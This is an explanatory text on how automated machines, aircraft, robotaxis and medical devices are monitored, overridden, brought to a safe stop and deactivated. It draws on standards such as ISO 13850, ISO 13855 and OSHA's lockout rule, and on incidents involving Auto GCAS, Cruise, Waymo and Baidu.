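The substitute can also be another program. In the *Simplex architecture*, a complex controller that no one can fully verify normally runs the system, while a monitor checks whether a simpler, verified controller could still bring the system to safety. The monitor switches control to the simpler controller just before that becomes impossible. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* treats Simplex as one form of *run-time assurance*, the practice of filtering a controller's commands while the system operates.

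The monitor has to check more than whether the system has broken a rule yet. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not crashed, but it can no longer avoid crashing. The tutorial calls the states that break no rule the *constraint set*, and the smaller group of states from which the system can keep obeying the rules indefinitely the *safe set*. The switch has to happen before the system leaves the safe set.

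For example, suppose a robot approaches a wall at 2 m/s under the control of an unproven program. The backup controller can only brake, at 1 m/s², and the monitor checks the distance to the wall every 0.1 seconds. With speed v and braking a, the robot needs v²/2a to stop, which is 4/2 = 2 m. If the monitor leaves the program in command, it cannot intervene until the next check, by which time the robot has travelled another 0.2 m. It should therefore switch as soon as the distance falls below

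v²/2a + v × Δt = 2.0 + 0.2 = 2.2 m,

where Δt is the time between checks.

If one check finds the wall 2.25 m away, the program stays in control. The next check finds it 2.05 m away, so the backup brakes and the robot stops 5 cm short of the wall. With a threshold of 2.0 m, the monitor would have switched to the backup one check later, at 1.85 m, and the robot would have hit the wall at just over 0.5 m/s while still braking.

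The 2.2 m includes no safety margin, and it relies on assumptions that may not hold. The table changes them one at a time.

| Changed assumption | Distance at which to switch |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2 m |
| The program can accelerate at 1 m/s² until the next check | 2.41 m |
| The brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond | 2.6 m |
| A slippery floor reduces braking to 0.8 m/s² | 2.7 m |
| The monitor checks only every 0.5 seconds | 3.0 m |

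Returning command to the program needs a separate rule. As the robot slows, the distance it needs to stop shrinks, so under the same formula the program would regain command a few centimetres from the wall and lose it again a moment later. A stricter condition, such as a complete stop followed by a person's approval, prevents this.

Simplex is attractive because engineers need to verify only the monitor, the backup and the switch between them. They can replace or retrain the main controller without repeating that work. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes run-time assurance as the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers, until engineers can prove properties of neural networks directly. It cites a standard from the standards body ASTM as one of the first sets of recommendations for this kind of certification.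 However, the guarantee depends on the model of the machine. If the real brakes are weaker than the modelled ones, the proof does not apply to the real robot. Engineers also still need some confidence in the main controller, which run-time assurance supplements but does not replace.

An aircraft has no equally simple formula, so the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the present state and see where it leads. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, express the test as

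h_I = min { h_b after T seconds, the lowest h on the way }.

Here h is at or above zero while the aircraft stays within its limits, such as a minimum altitude, and h_b is at or above zero once the aircraft has reached a condition that the backup can maintain indefinitely. T is the length of time simulated. If h_I is at or above zero, the backup can still recover the aircraft without breaking a limit on the way.

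Their system blends the pilot's commands with the backup's, whereas Simplex would switch between controllers. A number λ (lambda) between 0 and 1 sets how much the backup contributes. At 0 the pilot's command passes unchanged, at 1 the backup has full command, and in between the backup gets more weight as the aircraft nears a limit. The researchers tested the system on a modified F-16 fighter in 14 scenarios over five flights, with limits on acceleration, altitude and the area in which the aircraft could fly. The system kept the aircraft within these limits even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them.

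Fourteen scenarios are enough to show that the method works on a real aircraft, but not to estimate how often it would fail over years of service. Blending also makes it harder to show who is in command. A pilot who feels only a slightly sluggish response may not realise that the backup is already contributing, so the display should show the backup's share of control.

### Brief interventions

People often want to change what a system does briefly, without taking it out of use. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that designers should provide for this systematically. Herrmann defines an intervention as temporary. The automation stays active in the background and resumes after a set time, after a certain event or when the person allows it.

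The main example is the brake assistant in lorries, which prevents rear-end collisions. When a car joins the motorway just ahead of a lorry, the assistant may brake unnecessarily. Some drivers switch it off near junctions and forget to switch it on again. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant briefly, after which it comes back on and signals that it is active. The vehicle needs to record each use of the button, because if drivers press it at every junction, the manufacturer should change the assistant itself.

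Herrmann ranks interventions in six levels by the mental effort they require:

1. Pausing the system, for example halting an automatic parking manoeuvre until some children have passed.
2. Taking detailed control for a while, as when driving through roadworks.
3. Temporarily changing a setting or rule, such as a lower speed on a scenic road.
4. Changing a setting to see what happens.
5. Changing how the system will behave during some future period.
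6. Influencing several connected systems while allowing for side effects.

The same levels apply to software that decides individual cases. Delaying one automatic order from a warehouse until a storm has passed is a first-level intervention. Herrmann derived the ranking from a theory of how people plan and regulate their actions, and did not test it on users.

People hesitate to use an emergency stop because restarting the machine afterward can be slow and expensive. They may let a bad process continue or find an unofficial workaround. A brief intervention is quicker and cheaper to recover from, which should make people more willing to act early.

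But an automatic return is safe only if the system works properly and the unusual situation has ended. If a robot arm moves wrongly because of a faulty sensor, pausing it for 30 seconds only postpones the next wrong movement, which could happen while a technician is leaning over it. An emergency stop is better here because the machine stays still until someone deliberately restarts it. The lorry's timer may also expire while the driver is still in merging traffic. A brief intervention therefore can't replace an emergency stop, and a machine that can injure people may need both.

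Existing rules on how a system resumes after a person overrides it vary by function. The FAA allows an automatic throttle to stay engaged while a pilot moves the thrust levers by hand, which permits a short correction. Under the United Nations regulation, pressing the brake firmly during automated lane keeping leads to either a full takeover or a stop, and the driver must deliberately switch the system on again. That caution seems right for a system that steers, since the driver and the software could steer in different directions if it resumed unexpectedly. With a brake assistant, the greater danger is that it stays off, so it makes more sense for it to resume automatically.

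### When automation overrules the person

A person's command is sometimes more dangerous than the system's. The introduction to the United Nations regulation states that drivers can override lane keeping "at any time", but its detailed rules allow the software to reduce or suppress a driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. The software may also delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre until the immediate risk has passed.

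The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on fighter aircraft takes control from a pilot who is about to fly into the ground. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* describes it as run-time assurance with a human as the main controller. The arrangement is the same as in Simplex, except that the pilot takes the place of the unproven program. Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, so engineers can inspect how it works.

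In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor, in another jet, shouted over the radio for the pilot to recover. The aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground, as *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* recounts. No warning or override button could have helped because the pilot was unconscious.

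Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path from its position and altitude and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. After a recovery, it returns control to the pilot. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, a 2016 article in a US Air Force magazine, lists the system's priorities in order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Collision prevention comes last because a system that disrupts ordinary low flying, or injures pilots with violent manoeuvres, would not stay switched on. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) likewise requires that a recovery not injure the pilot or damage the aircraft's structure. To avoid interfering, Auto GCAS acts only after a pilot would already have pulled up.

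This late timing conflicts with the pilot's power to override, because a system that waits until the last moment has no height in reserve for an override. The test team at first let pilots override the recovery at any time. Mark Skoog, who worked on the tests, explained that an override lasting 0.3 seconds could use up hundreds of feet of additional height, according to an account held by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR. In the 2016 dive, the aircraft was losing more than 900 feet a second, or about 270 feet in 0.3 seconds.

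The team therefore set the arbiter to block the pilot's roll and yaw inputs during a recovery, since they could spoil it. Pilots could still pull up harder, within the aircraft's limits, because that helps to avoid the ground. They could also switch the system off completely with a paddle on the control stick or a push of 19 pounds. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, confirms that the system has a pilot override. The override leaves the final decision to a conscious pilot, who may know that the map is wrong.

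The safety record supports the design. Shapiro reports that the system performed 1,670 automatic recoveries in development without a failure. If these were independent trials, they would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below roughly 1 in 560. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. In 2016 the Air Force expected it to save 10 lives over the F-16's remaining service life. Pilots resisted the system at first, but their opinion reversed within weeks of its introduction, according to Skoog in AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*.

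The argument applies only partly to other machines. The ground does not move, its position is mapped, and a pilot almost never has a good reason to fly into it. A driver who swerves towards a parked car, however, may be avoiding a child the sensors have missed. Software that blocks the swerve has to be right about everyone else on the road as well as about the parked car. A designer who wants automation to overrule people should therefore show that it has better information about the particular hazard than they do, and that they would react too late.

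## Disengaging a system and bringing it to a safe stop

The first step in disengaging a system is to stop it. The rules for stopping factory machinery are the most developed, and much of their logic also applies to process plants and driverless cars.

### What an emergency stop must do

An *emergency stop* is a stop function that a person starts with one action, such as hitting a red button, to avert or reduce a hazard. The international standard for it is ISO 13850, published as ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015). The 2015 edition is still current, although ISO began a periodic review of it in October 2025. Its main requirements are:

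- The stop works at all times and overrides every other function in every operating mode. It must not impair other protective functions, such as releasing trapped people or putting out a fire.
- Once someone has pressed the button, the machine stops without further help and without creating new hazards.
- The stop holds until a person deliberately resets it, and no start command works on the stopped operations in the meantime.
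- Resetting the stop does not start the machine.

An accident with an underground drilling machine illustrates the last requirement. A contractor had programmed the output for the hydraulic motor to stay latched on, so the motor started by itself when the machine recovered from an emergency stop. A hose flexed and struck the operator, according to Control Design's *How to design emergency stops for machine uptime and operator safety*.

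Under ISO 13850, a person should not have to consider the consequences before pressing an emergency stop button. The designers must have considered them in advance. If a worker first has to check whether a robot is holding something heavy over a colleague, the emergency stop does not comply with the standard.

The same principle suits a robotaxi, although the standard was written for machinery. A passenger who feels ill cannot be expected to judge where the car should stop. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, recommends a passenger control that brings the car to a controlled stop, as its director explained in WardsAuto. The company's fleet staff may then restart the car, but they should speak to the passenger first, because the emergency may be inside the car, where its driving sensors cannot detect it.

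ISO 13850 treats the emergency stop as an addition to guards and other safeguards, and forbids using it to replace them. The standard also exempts machines whose risk an emergency stop would not reduce.

Each stop button has a *span of control*, the section of machinery that it stops. Suppose one robot on a packing line passes boxes to another. If a button stops only the second robot, the first may keep dropping boxes on anyone who comes to help. The designer can widen the span to include both robots or make the first stop whenever the second does.

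The standard uses "disengagement" to mean unlatching the emergency stop button after a stop, which is nearly the opposite of disengaging the machine. In a maintenance log, "emergency stop disengaged at 14:10" therefore probably means that someone released the button and the machine could run again.

### The three stop categories

A separate standard, IEC 60204-1, covers the electrical equipment of machines and defines three *stop categories*, which differ in when the motors lose power. For each category, the table gives a machine it suits and one on which it would be dangerous.

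| Category | What happens | Suitable for | Dangerous for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power immediately | A short conveyor carrying light boxes, which friction stops almost at once | A walking humanoid robot, which falls over |
| 1 | The motors brake the machine, then lose power | A large centrifuge, which would otherwise coast for minutes | A robot arm with a faulty motor controller, which keeps its power during the stop |
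| 2 | The motors brake the machine and keep their power | A machine tool waiting for its next part, with its motors holding the tool in position | A press that a worker reaches into to clear a jam, since a fault could move it |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment, according to the standard as quoted in a manual from the motor manufacturer JVL. Category 2 is unsuitable for emergencies because the motors can still move the machine. wenglor's *Stop Category* limits category 2 to changes of operating mode.

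The choice between a category 0 and a category 1 stop depends on whether the machine is safe without power and whether its controller can still be trusted. In a category 1 stop, a Universal Robots arm continues along its programmed path while it slows down. In a category 0 stop, each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave the path and hit something beside it. Universal Robots' *Glossary* nevertheless assigns category 0 to faults in the safety-related parts of the control system. A controller that has failed can't be relied on to keep the arm on its path.

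Schneider Electric likewise warns users of one of its products that the controlled part of a category 1 stop is not safety-relevant. A timer can limit the damage by cutting the power after a fixed delay, whether or not the machine has slowed. If the delay is half a second and the controller fails to brake, an arm moving at 1 m/s travels another 50 cm before the power is cut. The designer should assume that the controller will fail to brake, and keep people at least 50 cm further away.

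Removing power can also release whatever the power was holding, such as a steel plate on an electromagnet or a raised arm. ISO 13850 therefore notes that magnetic chucks and brakes may have to keep working through an emergency stop. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires lifting machines to be built so that their loads cannot fall freely or creep dangerously, even if the power supply fails completely. A common solution is a brake that electricity holds open and a spring closes when the power is cut.

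A spring-loaded brake does not help a machine that has to keep moving to stay upright. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out that cutting power to a walking humanoid may cause a fall more dangerous than the original hazard. Before it loses power, such a robot needs to crouch or sit in a controlled way, which requires enough energy and working joints. ISO's *Robotics*, a draft standard for self-balancing industrial robots, was still under committee review in June 2026.

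### How far away people must be

A stop protects people only if the machine comes to rest before they reach it. ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance between a hazard and the device that detects someone approaching, such as a *light curtain*, a row of light beams that triggers a stop when a person breaks one. The 2010 edition used the formula

S = K × T + C,

where S is the distance, K the speed at which a person approaches, T the total time the machine takes to stop, and C an allowance for how far someone can reach past the detector before it responds. At a walking speed of 1,600 mm/s, with a stopping time of 0.45 seconds and no allowance for reach, the distance is 1,600 × 0.45 = 720 mm.

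The current edition, published in November 2024, replaces this with

S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z,

as Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* explains. D_DS takes the place of C. It covers reaching over, through or under the detection field, according to Controls, Drives & Automation, and the designer uses the largest of the allowances that apply. Z is new and covers such things as measurement error and brakes that weaken with use.

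Suppose a light curtain guards a robot with the same 0.45-second stopping time. This example uses invented allowances of 130 mm for reach and 50 mm for Z.

1. The designer adds up the stopping time. The curtain and the safety controller take 0.10 seconds to respond, the robot takes 0.30 seconds to come to rest, and a tolerance adds 0.05 seconds. If the designer measures the time instead, the highest of ten measurements counts.
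2. An arm moves faster than a walking person, so the first calculation uses 2,000 mm/s. This gives 2,000 × 0.45 + 130 + 50 = 1,080 mm.
3. Because the result exceeds 500 mm, the standard allows the designer to use 1,600 mm/s instead, provided that the final distance is at least 500 mm. This gives 720 + 130 + 50 = 900 mm.

The curtain therefore has to be 900 mm from the nearest point the robot can reach, compared with 720 mm under the old formula with C at zero. The new formula also gives 720 mm when both allowances are zero. An engineer who reuses the old figure without checking the allowances may place the curtain too close.

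The distance is also correct only if the stopping time is. If worn brakes add a tenth of a second, the robot needs another 160 mm, more than three times the invented Z. Someone has to remeasure the stopping time during the machine's life and, if it has increased, either move the curtain or repair the brakes.

Placing a light curtain far enough away is impractical for machines that stop slowly. A centrifuge that coasts for 20 seconds would need one 32 m away. The designer can instead shorten the stop with a category 1 brake or physically keep people out. The EU regulation requires a guard to stay locked until the risk has ended if a person could reach the danger zone before then.

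The 2024 edition also covers machines that move towards people, which matters for autonomous carts and mobile robots. If the direction from which a person will approach is unknown, the formula gains a term S_M for the distance the machine itself travels. Suppose a cart moves at 1,000 mm/s, takes 0.2 seconds to respond and then brakes at 2,000 mm/s², without accelerating first. Braking takes 0.5 seconds, so T is 0.7 seconds, and

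S_M = 1,000 × 0.7 − (2,000 / 2) × 0.5² = 450 mm.

Meanwhile a person can walk 1,600 mm/s × 0.7 s = 1,120 mm towards it. The cart must therefore detect people at least 1,570 mm away, plus the two allowances. If its scanner reaches only 1,200 mm, the cart has to slow to about 0.7 m/s, even before the allowances are added. An autonomous machine can adjust its speed continuously, slowing where shelves block its view.

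### Shutting down a process unit in order

Some machines, like process plants, have to shut down in a fixed order, and ISO 13850 lists a predetermined sequence among the ways to stop "in an appropriate manner".

A stirred tank in which two chemicals react and give off heat shows how the order matters in a process plant. The figures are invented. The tank holds 5,000 kg of liquid at 90 °C. One chemical is already inside, and a pump slowly feeds in the other. The reaction produces 500 kW of heat, which water in a cooling jacket carries away. Above 120 °C the mixture starts to decompose and produce gas.

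If an operator cuts power to the whole unit, the feed stops, but so do the stirrer and the cooling pump. The tank still contains 200 kg of the second chemical, unreacted, which will release 2,000 kJ per kilogram, or 400 MJ in total. Warming the liquid by 1 °C takes 10 MJ, so the remaining chemical can raise its temperature by 40 °C, enough to pass the decomposition point. With heat released at 500 kW, the liquid would reach 120 °C in 10 minutes. The real time would probably be shorter, because most reactions speed up as they get hotter.

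A safe shutdown therefore removes the source of heat first and the cooling last:

1. Close the feed valve and stop the feed pump, so that no more of the second chemical enters.
2. Shut off any steam or electric heating.
3. Turn the cooling up to its maximum and keep the stirrer running. Without stirring, the liquid in the middle of the tank can overheat while the liquid near the wall is cool.
4. Watch the temperature. If it keeps rising, inject a chemical that stops the reaction, or drain the contents into a larger tank of cold liquid.
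5. If the pressure rises too far, vent the gas to equipment that can burn or absorb it.
6. Once samples show that the second chemical has reacted and the liquid has cooled, stop the stirrer and then the cooling.
7. Close the remaining valves and isolate the tank from the rest of the plant.

The sequence should depend on measurements rather than a timer. A program that stops the cooling after 30 minutes would be wrong on a day when the tank contains twice as much unreacted chemical as usual.

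The shutdown order also determines how each part should fail. If the valves lose power or air pressure, one spring should close the feed valve and another should open the cooling valve. The stirrer and cooling pump need emergency power, since a power cut is one of the most likely triggers for the shutdown.

The units connected to the tank also need a shutdown sequence. If another unit supplies the feed continuously, closing the valve diverts its output, perhaps to a storage tank with an hour's capacity, and operators have to slow or stop the upstream unit before that tank fills. An AI system that controls several units therefore needs a shutdown procedure for each unit and one for the whole plant, and ordinary control software has to be able to run all of these without the AI system.

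### The minimal risk condition

A driverless car has to choose where to stop as well as how. The *minimal risk manoeuvre* is the driving that brings the car to its minimal risk condition. It resembles a category 1 stop for machinery, because the car stays under control until it has stopped.

The simplest manoeuvre is to brake in the lane. The stopping distance is again v²/2a, and the time is v/a. At 100 km/h, or 27.8 m/s, and 4 m/s², that is

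27.8² / 8 ≈ 97 m and 27.8 / 4 ≈ 7 s.

On a slippery road that allowed only 2.5 m/s², the car would need about 154 m and 11 seconds.

Braking harder shortens the stop but endangers the traffic behind. Suppose the driver behind is also travelling at 100 km/h, reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the driverless car brakes at 4 m/s², that driver must be at least 14 m behind to avoid a collision. If it brakes at 8 m/s², the gap must be about 58 m, which is more than many drivers leave. Hard braking makes sense when there is something in the road ahead, but seldom when the car has only lost a sensor.

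After stopping in the lane, the car is still an obstacle. It can reduce the danger by driving further, to the hard shoulder, a lay-by or a depot, but each option demands more of a system that has already lost something. If the nearest lay-by is 1 km away, reaching it at 60 km/h takes a minute. The car needs enough sensing to change lanes, along with working steering, brakes and power. Designers therefore need several manoeuvres, and a rule that picks the best one that the remaining equipment can perform:

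| What still works | Where the car should stop |
|---|---|
| Everything needed for driving, but conditions ahead are unsuitable | A depot or legal parking space before those conditions begin |
| Steering, brakes and sensing on all sides | The nearest lay-by or hard shoulder |
| Steering, brakes and forward sensing only | In its lane, with hazard lights on |
| Brakes only | In its lane, as soon as possible |

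Whether a stopped car has reached a minimal risk condition also depends on the traffic and the expected wait. A car that stops across a junction to wait for instructions may block an ambulance.

The car also has to stay stopped if moving could make things worse. Under the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, the car may not move off again after such a manoeuvre without manual input. A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to give that input, so its software or remote staff must decide whether it should move.

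### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but ran over her and stopped. Its software classified the event as a collision with the side of the car and wrongly began to pull over out of traffic instead of staying stopped. The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) before stopping again.

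The vehicle was right to stop at first, but its software was badly designed because it could start moving again after a collision without establishing where the person was. Pulling over is sensible after a minor scrape with another car because it clears the lane, but even a slow movement can be deadly after contact with a pedestrian. If the software cannot tell which kind of collision has occurred, it should remain stationary and wait for a person to check, because a blocked lane usually does less harm than driving over someone.

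California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks later, and the company paused its driverless service across the United States. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles to correct the rule that had failed, so that the vehicles would remain stationary in similar collisions. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

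A car that stays put after every collision may be hit again, for example if it stops in a fast lane of a motorway at night after a light bump. An operator can reduce this risk by giving remote staff camera views around and beneath the car and letting them authorise it to move once they have confirmed that nobody is near it. The car should still stay put by default, since the connection to remote staff may be down.

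### Fleets halted in traffic

Cars can also fail by staying still when they should move, as Waymo's did on 20 December 2025. A substation fire cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that the requests arrived faster than staff could answer.

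*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials, using Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, gives a similar number, but for robotaxis rather than stoppages. The count of stoppages is more plausible because one car can stall several times.

In January 2026 a Waymo representative told California's utilities commission that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). SFCTA put the number at three or more in its summary of a March hearing. One ambulance was delayed 40 minutes, and stalled cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by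 hand.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment, when its fleet was smaller. Such a system can fail suddenly when requests arrive faster than workers can answer them. Suppose ten remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, and so can answer 20 a minute between them. On an ordinary evening, five requests arrive each minute and cars hardly wait. In an outage, 30 arrive each minute and the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait 15 minutes. These figures are invented because Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote staff it had.

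Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) noted that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to free the cars in a particular order. A queue that treats each request separately cannot set that order, so staff may respond first to a car that is still blocked by another.

Two of Waymo's design choices were therefore at fault. Its cars relied on human confirmation in a situation that could affect much of the fleet at once, and they waited in the road when the answer was late. A time limit on the wait would have been safer. Once it expired, a car that had not touched anyone or anything would clear the junction and park. The car would still need to sense its surroundings well enough to cross safely, but Waymo has said that its cars can normally do so at dark signals.

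Waymo eventually stopped the fleet in orderly stages, much as a chemical plant is shut down. It announced a little after 7 p.m. that it had suspended rides, according to Mission Local (2025). After it stopped taking new trips, it told its cars to pull over and park in safe places, then brought them back to depots in waves. The cars returned to service the next day.

After the outage, Waymo gave its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with less help. It also gave its hotline staff more training and began to prioritise urgent problems. "Absolutely we did not perform well in that regard," Sam Cooper of Waymo said, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The software change should reduce requests for help in the next power cut, but a flood or a large crowd could still cause a surge. A limit on how long a car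 waits in the road would help in those cases too.

The California DMV issued new rules on 28 April 2026, described in its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, whereas one response from Waymo during the outage had taken almost an hour. They must also give first responders a way to override the car manually. Emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of receiving the message. The rules also require data on vehicle immobilisations, which the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* limits to cars operating without a driver.

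The department put a draft of these rules out for comment in April 2025, so the power cut did not prompt them. The rules address communication better than they address stalled cars, because an order to leave an area does not help when a car is boxed in by other cars or has lost its connection.

The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. Three days later, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, as recorded in The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. A car with an empty battery cannot pull over, so operators should reserve enough charge for the manoeuvre and send a car to park before it starts using the reserve.

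The March 2026 stoppage of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan was more abrupt. The police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. and suspected a system failure, according to Caixin Global (2026). Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that cars stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and that some passengers were trapped for up to two hours. The police recorded no injuries, but videos showed other vehicles rear-ending stopped robotaxis, according to Wang in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*.

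Customer service staff blamed network problems, according to the trade site EVMagz, but Baidu had not given an official cause at the time, so it is unclear which component failed. The design still appears weak, because one failure stopped many cars at once and they did not move themselves out of traffic. If a lost network connection was responsible, each car should have been able to reach the roadside using only its own computer and sensors. If an update or a command from Baidu's servers was responsible, Baidu should have sent it to a few cars at a time.

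The Chinese authorities responded by suspending new robotaxi licences, calling for a review and barring companies across the industry from adding driverless vehicles to their fleets, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026). The limit on fleet size keeps the next simultaneous failure from being larger, but does not make it less likely. To check whether the cars have improved, a regulator could disconnect some from the network on a closed road and see where they stop.

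## Deactivating a system for good

A machine halted by its emergency stop can often run again the same day. Deactivation has to prevent the machine from being restarted, and organisations can do this more or less thoroughly. The table gives four degrees of permanence for a factory robot.

| Degree | What someone has done | What reverses it | What proves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off | Pressed the stop button | Anyone pressing start | Very little, since a robot waiting for a signal looks the same |
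| Locked against restart | Opened the main power switch and padlocked it | The key, or a pair of bolt cutters | The lock, a dead start button and no voltage at the motors |
| Made incapable of running | Taken out the motor controllers | Fitting and testing new ones | An inspection that finds them missing |
| Destroyed | Scrapped the robot | Building another | A scrap dealer's certificate that matches the serial number |

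Software has the same degrees of deactivation. An administrator can stop a program, withdraw everyone's permission to start it, remove it from the servers or erase every copy.

Only the last two degrees always take new work to reverse. Whether a padlocked robot is deactivated depends on what its owner has decided. It is only disengaged if a technician may unlock it after changing a bearing, but it is deactivated if it may not run until a safety committee approves it again. An organisation can cause trouble by carrying out a permanent decision with a temporary measure, for example by retiring a function but leaving its code on the server.

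### Locking out a machine

In standard 1910.147, *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* (2019), the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers to isolate a machine before anyone services it if an unexpected start or release of energy could injure that person. *Lockout* means putting a lock on an *energy-isolating device*, such as a disconnect switch or a valve, so that nobody can operate the machine until the lock comes off.

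Push buttons and selector switches do not count as energy-isolating devices. They only send a signal to the machine's control circuit, and a fault in that circuit could still start the machine. A software command that disables a robot has the same weakness, so a technician should not rely on such a command alone when entering the robot's cell.

The standard sets the order of work:

1. Before the shutdown, the employee finds out what kinds of energy the machine uses, how much of each, and how to control them.
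2. The employee shuts the machine down in an orderly way, so that the stop does not create a new hazard.
3. The employee operates every isolating device. A robot with an air-powered gripper has at least two, the power switch and the air valve.
4. The employee locks each device in its safe position. The lock identifies the person who applied it.
5. The employee releases or restrains any stored energy, for example by bleeding off the compressed air and propping up a raised arm.
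6. The employee verifies the isolation before starting work. If energy could build up again, the checks continue until the work is finished or that possibility has passed.

The sixth step catches mistakes that locking a switch doesn't. Suppose an electrician locks a switch labelled "Robot 4", but someone rewired the panel after the switch was labelled and it now feeds Robot 5. Robot 4 still has power, even though the paperwork is complete. Pressing its start button would probably expose the mistake, but an open guard could keep the robot still even with the power on. A voltage measurement at its motors is better evidence.

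Employers may use a warning tag where a switch cannot take a lock. OSHA requires them to teach workers that a tag provides no physical restraint and may create "a false sense of security". Similarly, a comment in a program that reads "no longer used" does not stop the code from running.

The employee who applied a lock normally has to remove it. If that employee is away, the employer may remove it under a documented procedure, after confirming that the employee is not on the site and making reasonable efforts to contact them. The employer must also make sure the employee knows the lock is gone before they resume work. When a crew works on a machine, each member puts a personal lock on a shared lockbox or similar device, which keeps the machine isolated until the last member has finished.

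Under OSHA's lockout standard, every lockout is meant to end with a restart. Before restoring power, employees check that the machine is intact and that everyone is clear of it. The standard covers servicing and maintenance, and OSHA has given employers inconsistent answers about machines they do not intend to run again.

OSHA (2006) told one consultant that putting lockout devices on equipment taken out of service for business reasons, such as poor efficiency or a planned sale, violated the standard. OSHA reasoned that the locks had to keep a single meaning for employees to remain effective. In November, OSHA (2025) told another consultant that nothing prohibits a lockout device on abandoned or out-of-service equipment, because the device is still controlling energy. It also set no limit on how long a lock may stay on while a machine waits for a part. The 2025 letter does not mention the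 2006 letter.

The consultant who prompted the 2025 letter described a company that uses a separate kind of lock for equipment that is out of service. This is a sensible way to avoid the conflict, as long as nobody is exposed to the machine's energy. OSHA requires workers to verify the machine's isolation and apply a proper lockout device before they work on it again. A passer-by can tell from the separate lock that the machine is not awaiting an ordinary repair. The lock doesn't show whether the owner has withdrawn permission to run the machine, so the owner has to record that decision elsewhere.

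### Turning off an implanted defibrillator

An *implantable cardioverter-defibrillator* (ICD) monitors the heart and treats dangerously fast rhythms, either with rapid pacing or with an electric shock. It can also pace a heart that beats too slowly. When a patient is dying, shocks can cause suffering without reversing the underlying illness. Clinicians can then turn off the treatment for fast rhythms and leave the ordinary pacing on, so they deactivate one function of the device and keep the rest. They have two ways to stop the shocks:

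| | Magnet placed over the device | Reprogramming |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks | Suspended while the magnet is in place, on most devices | Off until someone restores them |
| Ordinary pacing | Unchanged on most devices | Unchanged |
| What reverses it | Moving the magnet, or the passage of time on some devices | A clinician with the programming equipment |
| What proves it | A tone, on some devices | The settings, read back from the device |

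*Device deactivation* is the usual medical term for the second method. *Device deactivation should be discussed when goals of medical care change*, a paper in a Canadian medical journal, describes it as painless and reversible. A qualified member of the pacemaker team does it at the bedside, with the consent of the patient or whoever decides for them. Restoring the shocks needs no surgery, but it does take a new decision about the patient's care, so this method counts as deactivation as defined here, while the magnet only disengages the function.

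The magnet is also not fully dependable, because its effect varies by manufacturer and model. Özkartal, Demarchi and colleagues (2022) review these differences in *Perioperative Management of Patients with Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*. Clinicians can program some Abbott and Boston Scientific defibrillators to ignore a magnet altogether. On Microport devices, a magnet also strengthens the pacing pulses. Some Boston Scientific models beep as long as the magnet is in place, but Medtronic's signal lasts only 10 to 30 seconds, so staff may not notice if the magnet slips after that.

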